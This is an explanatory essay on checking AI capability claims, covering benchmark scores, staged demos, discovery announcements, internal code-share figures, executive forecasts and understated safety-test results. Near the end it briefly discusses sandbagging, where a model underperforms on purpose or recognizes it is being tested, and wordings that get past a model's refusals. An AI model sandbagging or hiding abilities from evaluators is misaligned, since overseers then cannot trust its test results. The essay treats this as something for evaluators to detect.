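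A benchmark's limits on computation can change while its questions stay the same. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI now lets a model use up to a million tokens (fragments of words) per problem and run its own Python code. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept hitting the old one, and it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. A FrontierMath score from October 2025 and one from December are therefore, in practice, results from different tests.

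A benchmark score also depends on who ran the test. A developer knows its own model best and can usually get a higher score from it than an outside tester can. It also chooses which run to publish. Independent testers have less reason to favor the model, but technical problems can distort their results. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the model scored 2%, or one problem out of 48. Network errors affected eight other problems, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

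Independence is also a matter of degree. xAI paid Epoch AI for that evaluation and gave it free computing power. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. Its publication of a score as low as 2% supports the second claim.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions in training. This often happens by accident, when someone posts the questions online and developers collect them with other training text. The effect is easy to estimate if one knows how many questions leaked, but usually nobody outside the company does. A model that could solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorized 20% of the answers, will score 20% + (0.4 × 80%), or 52%.

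A developer might also have legitimate access to the questions. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns these problems and can see them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set. The Decoder reports that an agreement kept Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's funding until the o3 announcement, when Epoch AI disclosed it in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. Epoch AI has since conceded that it had not been clear enough about the relationship.

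None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. If it had, o3 would probably have scored higher than 25%, and the released model higher than 10%. But mathematicians who contributed problems, and rivals who had not seen them, had good reason to want to know. In such a case, the useful check is to compare the model's score on the holdout set with its score on the problems its developer could see. If the two scores are about the same, leakage does not explain the result.

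New questions are the best protection against memorized answers. xAI wrote that the 2025 AIME had come out only seven days earlier, so Grok 3 had probably not memorized the answers, whatever else was wrong with the comparison. Comparing scores on old and new questions can reveal whether the old ones leaked into the training data, but only if the test is long enough. Grok 3 mini scored 95.8% on the 2024 exam and 90.8% on the 2025 one. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so the five-point gap is one and a half questions, which is too small to show a leak.

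Errors in the answer key usually lower scores, and they can be common even in tests written by experts. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Readers can check this figure in the changelog, which lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of the original 350. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or removed. Both sides in the o3 dispute had used the uncorrected problems.

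Some of these errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 on one Tier 4 problem. On one of the public problems, several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one. If a test's answer key contains errors, a score of 100% would be more worrying than 95%, because a model that matches the wrong answers has probably seen the key.

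### Fair comparisons and chance

Most launch posts contain a comparison, which can mislead even if every number in it is right. After the Astra launch, the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin points out that the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness, and admits that The Next Web, which published his article, had also published the two figures together. With the standard harness for both, the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%. With the other set-up, it would be roughly 99.9% to 23% if OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score from about 7.8%. Astra is far ahead either way, so the mismatched comparison exaggerated a real improvement.

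A benchmark can compare models fairly by giving them all the same harness or by running each in its own developer's software. Artificial Analysis takes the second approach in its index of coding ability, running Astra in OpenAI's Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code, and Meta's in Muse Code. This compares products, which is what most buyers want. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 67 on that index, about level with Anthropic's older Fable 5, and that Fable 5.1 led with 70. A comparison is unfair if a company's own model gets a custom harness and its rivals don't.

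The last check is whether the difference could be luck. A test is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a score of 25% on 300 questions, that is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of the time the true rate will be within two standard errors of the score, so here it is probably between 20% and 30%.

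Epoch AI prints these margins beside its scores, and they follow from the formula. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on 290 problems, with a margin of 3 points, and 19% on the 48 problems of Tier 4, with a margin of 6 points. Tier 4 has about a sixth as many problems, so its margin is about twice as large.

When two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 (the square root of 2.5² + 2.5²), so a lead of less than seven points could easily be chance. The o3 gap was 15 points, about four times its standard error of 3.7 (from 3.2 for OpenAI's 25.2% and 1.8 for Epoch AI's 10%), so it is unlikely to be chance. The Grok 3 comparison used only 30 questions, which gives a score of 86.6% a standard error of about 6 points. Even the corrected lead, 86.6% for OpenAI's model against 82% for Grok 3 mini, could easily be chance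 and is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

Testers can compare two models more precisely if both answered the same questions and the result for each question is available. Suppose two models answer 300 questions and get the same result on 260 of them. On the other 40, only the first model is right 28 times and only the second is right 12 times. The first model leads by 16 questions, or 5.3 points, which is too small to count as a real difference under the simple method. But if the models were equally good, those 40 questions should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 28 to 12 would happen less than 2% of the time. Outsiders can't do this calculation from a table of scores, so they need the question-by-question results.

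A standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which questions the testers happened to ask. It would not have helped anyone discover that Meta's rating belonged to another model.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

The dispute over whether a model scored 25% or 10% on FrontierMath is now history. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*), which OpenAI's launch post rounded to 98%. Later that month, the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Tier 4 is harder than the problems in the earlier dispute.

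The same checks apply to the new figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the corrected tier, two of them public. That leaves 41, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. The standard error formula works badly this close to 100%, but a better method puts the true rate between about 87% and just under 100%. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Correcting the test cannot explain much of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, Gemini 3 Pro's nine correct answers would have come from the 29 sound ones, which is 31%. Solving every problem at least once is also different from scoring 100% on a single run.

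A score this high also means the test can no longer rank the best models. Two models that both get 40 out of 41 may still differ greatly on harder mathematics.

A sound score can still measure something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. FrontierMath asks for definite answers, often whole numbers, that a program can check. Grading is quick, but the benchmark rewards finding an answer more than proving it, and much of a mathematician's work is proof. Models now write proofs too, but the evidence for that comes from published proofs. The "AGI" in ARC-AGI-3 stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark consists of abstract, turn-based games. Doing well at them is evidence that a model can explore and plan in unfamiliar situations, and ARC Prize says that it is not claiming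 AGI. Constantin writes that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" on the strength of the score. 李 gives a milder account, in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly said on a call that Astra might be where that era starts.

Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't settle what "intelligence" means either. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it came first on Epoch AI's index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. On Artificial Analysis's general index it scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Fable 5.1. Both groups run their tests independently of OpenAI and are probably competent, but they chose different tests and weighted them differently. Lee's breakdown is more useful than either total because it shows that Astra set a record in mathematics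 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Most scores also don't show whether a model will answer consistently when asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly, and the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

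So the best models could do everything on the test but did not do it every time. Chance errors could explain a fall of this size. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right about 89% of the time. A company that chains 20 such steps together, with nobody checking in between, should expect a flawless run only 54% of the time. A launch post can therefore truthfully report 97% while a customer who automates a long process finds the model unreliable.

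Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% is not a measure of AI's reliability on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. A firm that processes written contracts may therefore see fewer errors than in the test, and one that reads gauges from photographs may see more. There is little sign that Google designed the test to suit its own models, since a competitor's model came first, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

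## Checking demonstrations, discoveries and claims about work done

Benchmarks have set rules, but a company decides what counts as success when it films its model at work, announces a theorem or reports that AI writes most of its code. Often nobody else knows how many times the model failed. Much of the checking is therefore asking for the details that a benchmark would have supplied.

### Demonstrations

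On December 6, 2023, Google published a video that appeared to show a live conversation with its new Gemini model, in which a staff member talked, showed it things and played games, and the model answered at once. Google told Bloomberg that it had actually made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, then posted a second video showing how it really worked, and Android Authority noted that the model took four or five seconds to answer a typed question about a picture.

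The staff also helped Gemini more than the video suggests. In one scene, Gemini appears to work out that someone is playing rock, paper, scissors. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the staff had given it a series of images and the clue "Hint: it's a game". Recognizing that the hand shapes are part of a game is a large part of the puzzle, so the hint matters more than the missing seconds.

Google had disclosed most of this. It said in a line of the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it explained the prompts in a blog post published at the same time. But the video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, and most of those viewers will not have read a blog for developers. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes Hsiao as calling the video "completely real". This is true in that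 the model gave those answers, but an ordinary viewer would wrongly conclude that people could talk to Gemini and show it things.

The description gave no number of attempts, and that number can matter more than any edit. Suppose a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time. An unbroken take of all five will succeed about once in 400 attempts. A crew that films each step separately and keeps the good takes needs only about 17 attempts at individual steps, and the finished film looks much the same. Live demonstrations are better evidence of reliability, but still weak. A model that succeeds 37% of the time will succeed three times in a row in about one demonstration out of twenty.

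Some showcases now consist of finished work. The Decoder describes one from 2026 with eight scientific programs that coding agents had modernized or rewritten. In one project, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while they moved about 10,000 lines of an immunology program to a different software framework. Finished software is much easier to check than a film, because a biologist can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. But readers can't tell from eight successes how many other projects failed, and the reported speed-ups of more than 60 times presumably come from the best of the eight. According to The Decoder, the agents also lacked scientific judgement, so people had to supply it.

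### Discoveries

A company that announces a discovery is usually claiming that the result is new and correct, that it has credited the people whose work it built on, and that the model it names did the work. The company can mislead readers even if most of these claims are true.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems by Paul Erdős, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. The mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier posted that GPT-5 had identified ten of Erdős's problems that were "listed as open". The list is on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who uses "open" to mean "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, so Weil was wrong to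 call them unsolved. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

Sellke's version was accurate, at least for readers who knew how the list worked, so Weil introduced the error. Sherwood News pointed out that "found solutions" was also ambiguous, since one can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up. GPT-5 did do something useful. It found papers that Bloom, who keeps a database of 1,103 of these problems, didn't know about. OpenAI could have announced that as a success at searching the literature. A message to Bloom before posting would have prevented the mistake.

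By the following autumn, the biggest AI results in mathematics came with computer-checked proofs. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean proof at about 17 million lines. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) records that Alpöge released it with a four-page note. Lean removes the need to referee the proof by hand, which would be impossible at that length.

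However, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the announcement. For example, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1 ÷ 0 = 0. Experts know this convention and it does no harm, but it shows that a familiar symbol can have an unexpected meaning. The sensible check is to read the final theorem and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and to have Lean list the assumptions the proof relies on.

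OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows why checkers need to read the exact statement that was proved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the solution stops making sense after a finite time. People took this as a solution to the prize problem, as the title of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* shows. OpenAI then released the proof with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines, and said that it would not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that the published material narrowed the claim "in ways the announcement did not". The theorem is real, but it concerns a fluid that an outside force pushes, so "solved Navier–Stokes" was too broad a description. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this problem as less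 interesting than the unforced one and probably much easier, and adds that critics also disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

The number of attempts matters for discoveries too, and OpenAI has set a good example by disclosing it. In October 2026, it released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results, and said that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. That is roughly nine groups of results per hundred problems, or perhaps five confirmed ones, since about half of the output was unverified at the time. This rate is remarkable for open research problems, but readers could not have worked it out from "hundreds of new results" alone. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines give authors primary responsibility for correctness, but OpenAI named itself as the author and listed no people, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for mistakes.

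Companies also tend to name their best-known model when another model did part of the work. In February 2026, physicists including Andrew Strominger of Harvard reported a result that Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) credits to a "souped-up ChatGPT". The podcast SuperDataScience describes who did what. The physicists had worked out a complicated formula for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified it and guessed a general version within minutes. The physicists tested the guess against known rules, and a more powerful internal model was used for the proof. A customer who paid for GPT-5.2 Pro could therefore have expected it to make the guess but perhaps not to prove it. Likewise, the Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, running as 10,000 agents, that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than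 GPT-6 Astra".

A proof checker cannot settle who deserves credit for a proof. The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a dispute over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the larger question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on discoveries they have not yet published.

The clearest example is OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons. On October 26, 2026, the company released a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of the prize problem that Jaffe and Witten set out in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The other half is to prove a "mass gap", meaning roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.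 But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

Failing to credit earlier work properly is unfair to the people left out and overstates what a model can do. Finishing an argument that others have largely built takes a different ability from inventing it, and readers who don't know the earlier work will assume the model did both.

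*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper in the same field, lists by number the seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove. It dates the main ideas to before February 2026 and names the talks where the authors presented them. It also mentions that conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools were "extremely helpful", a kind of help that usually goes unrecorded. A company could write an equally exact paragraph about its own theorems.

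### Shares of code and research

AI companies also report how much of their own work their models do. These figures affect forecasts of how fast AI will improve, and outsiders can rarely recompute them. It helps to first identify each figure's numerator and denominator.

| Figure | What the company counted | What it compared that with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% (September 2026) | Code contributions that Claude wrote | All code contributions at the company |
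| Anthropic, over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) | Code contributed per engineer per day | The same in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 26% (August 2026) | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | All such work, based on a sample of tasks |
| OpenAI, 46% (October 2026) | Tasks that agents finished without human help | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave to agents |

The first two come from a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. The share of code depends heavily on what counts as code. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny put it at "pretty much 100%" across the company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders estimated more than 90% when they included scripts and experimental code.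 So the rise from 80% to 90% by September may be partly a change in what Anthropic counted.

The two figures in the filing are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer's output is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining 10% is still 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Engineers who have handed most of the writing to Claude are unlikely to be writing that much more themselves. Claude's share may be closer to 98%, which would still be "over 90%", or the two figures may count different things.

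The multiple also jumped from 8 in the previous quarter to 45. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the 8 as the increase for a typical engineer. If the 45 is an average, a few heavy users could account for most of the difference. For example, if nine engineers produce 8 times their old output and one produces 378 times, the average is 45.

Neither multiple measures productivity. A model may use 300 lines where a careful engineer would use 100, and an engineer who deletes 2,000 useless lines has improved the program. Coding is also only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week coding and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and waiting for tests. If coding becomes 45 times faster and nothing else changes, the engineer gets about 1.6 times as much done. In practice AI speeds up some of the other work too, so the real gain could be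 higher.

Better measures do give smaller numbers. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much, half of what the code count for that quarter suggested. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two models on one task, so it isn't direct evidence about the 45. But it measures the time needed to reach a given result, which is what most people mean by productivity.

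OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that figures for the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret. Its other volume figures need the same caution. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in the previous November, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as much. That presumably does not mean that legal staff did 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, but Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that it could sound like three extra researchers per person.

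Anthropic's 26% is closer to a measure of research, but it needs more explanation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude looked into how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

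Claude "leads" a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. A small improvement can push many tasks over that threshold at once, so the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times more useful. The figure's meaning also depends on how the categories are weighted. If the figure were a plain count, 26% would be about 98 of the 378 categories, and those could take up much more or much less than a quarter of the staff's time. The figure also doesn't mean that a quarter of the researchers were replaced or that research goes a quarter faster.

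Claude, as the rater, may overstate its own contribution or miss how much people did in conversations that left no record. To check for both errors, people should rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic should publish how often the two agree. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Some outside evidence is already available on the upper end of the scale. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers "No" on early evidence, which agrees with Anthropic's finding of no fully autonomous work.

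OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people tend not to delegate tasks they expect agents to fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figure for March as 23%, and reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have since changed what they assigned. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two jobs, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also understate improvement if researchers assign harder work as the agents get better.

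The length of each task is an estimate too, and so is the judgment of whether it succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Suppose it did the same for October, and 400 of 1,000 outcomes were uncertain. Then the 46% success rate would mean 276 successes among the other 600 tasks, and the true rate for all 1,000 could be from 28% to 68%. OpenAI could narrow that range by publishing how many tasks it left out.

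### Scoring a forecast

Executives also forecast what models will do, and a dated forecast is one of the few capability statements that anyone can check just by waiting. On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

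The first deadline was September 10, 2025 at the latest. In October, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. But in March, Fortune (2025) had reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced". Amodei's own phrase was "the code", which could mean all code or only the code at companies like these, and whether the forecast came true depends on which he meant.

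| What "the code" means | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All the code anyone writes | Under half of the projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showed any coding-agent activity in late 2025 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% in May 2026 | Probably wrong, perhaps by a year |
| Code for most teams at Anthropic | About 90%, by Amodei's account in October 2025 | Roughly right, if one takes his word |

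Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, so it must have been below half then. This doesn't give the true percentage of code written by AI, because projects differ in size and agents are not the only AI tools that write code, but it makes 90% hard to believe.

The first reading is the fairest. Amodei was talking about jobs in general and went on to predict the same for every industry, so few in the audience would have taken "the code" to mean Anthropic's. On that reading, he was wrong about the date but much less wrong about the direction. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code when Claude Code launched in February 2025, and anyone who predicted that the share would stay at that level was far more wrong than he was.

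The second half of the forecast is harder to score because of "may". If AI had written 30% of the world's code by March 2026, Amodei could still have said that it might have been otherwise. If he had given a probability, one could score the forecast, for example by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen gets 0.64, and someone who gives 50% gets 0.25. One score proves little, but a list of twenty would show whether an executive regularly predicts progress too early. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for AI as a whole, but it is too wide for a forecast due in six months, because almost any result would fall within it.

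In the autumn of 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month the company announced that it did. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it, and measured and judged its own success. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The system still passes because the definition allows human direction, but someone who pictured an intern working alone for three days would say OpenAI had missed its target.

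Readers can avoid these arguments by writing down, before a prediction's deadline, what would count as fulfilling it. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. Before then, someone should decide whose software to include, how much human review is compatible with "from start to finish", and who will measure AI's share of the work.

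## Looking for what was understated or left out

An understated claim can be harder to check than an exaggerated one. It may be a single line in a system card, such as "the model did not complete this task", that leaves out details that would change its meaning. The testers may have tried only a few times or given the model poor tools, or the company may have had a better model that it did not mention. These omissions matter most for dangerous abilities, because such a line can be enough to permit a release under the company's own safety framework.

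### What a failed test can rule out

Suppose testers ask a model 30 times to break into a well-defended network, and it fails every time. The model might still be able to do it, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of failing 30 independent tries in a row.

Thirty failures in 30 tries rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 9.5%. At that rate, 30 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, since (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 9.5%. When every try fails, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a good approximation of this upper limit. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 tries without a success, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

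A model that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. A model can therefore fail a company's test and still be able to do the task, and readers can't judge how likely that is without knowing the number of tries.

A model that works one time in twenty is of little use to a customer, but an attacker who can see whether an attack worked may run it again. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts give about ten successes.

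The formula also assumes that the tries can fail for different reasons. If a broken tool stopped the model every time, 30 failures provide about as much evidence as one. Ten tries at each of three tasks provide good evidence about those tasks but little about the hundreds of others that an attacker might choose.

All-or-nothing grading hides ability in long tasks. If a task has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time, there is about a 39% chance that it will fail the whole task in all of 30 attempts. An attacker can repeat just the step that went wrong, so a system card should give the results for each step.

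Tests of how much a model helps people have the same weakness. Suppose five of ten novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and three of another ten complete it without the model. The company can truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 22 points worse with the model to 62 points better, so the trial rules out very little.

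### Tests that did not get the model's best

Better tools doubled GPT-5's score on freelance projects, and a test for dangerous abilities can also understate what a model can do if its tools are poor. Refusals can lower the score further, because released models often refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses 80% of a test's questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly, it scores 14%. The same model may score 70% for anyone who finds a wording that gets past the refusals. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version without the safeguards, and the system card should make clear which version they tested.

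A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. METR could not set one, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

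Evaluators also often have little time. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the next model, Mythos 5.1. People who want to misuse a released model have months to learn how to get the most out of it. Anthropic did let METR see the model's reasoning, which makes it easier to tell whether the model was unable to do a task or misread the instructions.

The model itself may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is more likely to go undetected if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for scores that had fallen during training and checked the large drops by hand. It found nothing wrong, but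 still thought it could easily have missed subtle sandbagging.

Outsiders can do a rough version of this check by comparing a model's dangerous abilities with similar harmless ones. If a model is excellent at planning ordinary biology experiments but poor at planning the few that would help to make a weapon, someone should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since developers sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data, but the company should be able to explain it.

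### Thresholds that a result can slip under

A threshold turns a test result into a yes or no, so its wording can matter as much as the test. METR's phrase about Mythos 5 would also be true of a model that did nine-tenths of a long project alone, or finished one in three such projects. METR meant it as a narrow finding. Such wording becomes a problem if a company uses it for a threshold and treats everything below that threshold as safe.

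Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

By August, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were often badly drafted, so changing one is not suspicious in itself. Readers should still check the latest result against both the old and the new wording. If the model is below the threshold only under the new wording, the company should defend the revision.

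In August, much depended on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's Risk Report with a private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

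METR is right, because if an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is almost one half. Anthropic believed its estimate ran high, which lowers that chance somewhat, but nobody can measure such things to within 0.03. METR's analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty about the scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI as of October 2026, and called that a subjective estimate. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately reported the middle of Anthropic's estimate but left out how unsure the company was.

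The omission affected the verdict on the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has handled this kind of doubt better before. When it launched Opus 4 in 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards even though it had not determined whether the model had crossed a threshold for weapons. This is sensible when a test can't rule out an ability.

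### Models the public has not seen

When a company describes what its models can do, it usually means the ones it sells. The August Risk Report covered the period up to July 15, 2026, when Anthropic's strongest model was an internal one called Model 2. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, and less capable in some areas. Anthropic disclosed this small gap. The gap at OpenAI may have been larger in September, judging by the company's description of the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Reading only the system card of a released model would not reveal either gap.

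An unreleased model can do harm, and it can help build its successor for months before any customer sees it. So in its assessment of Anthropic, METR dated models by the day they became available to most of the company's employees, which shows progress better than launch dates do. But METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

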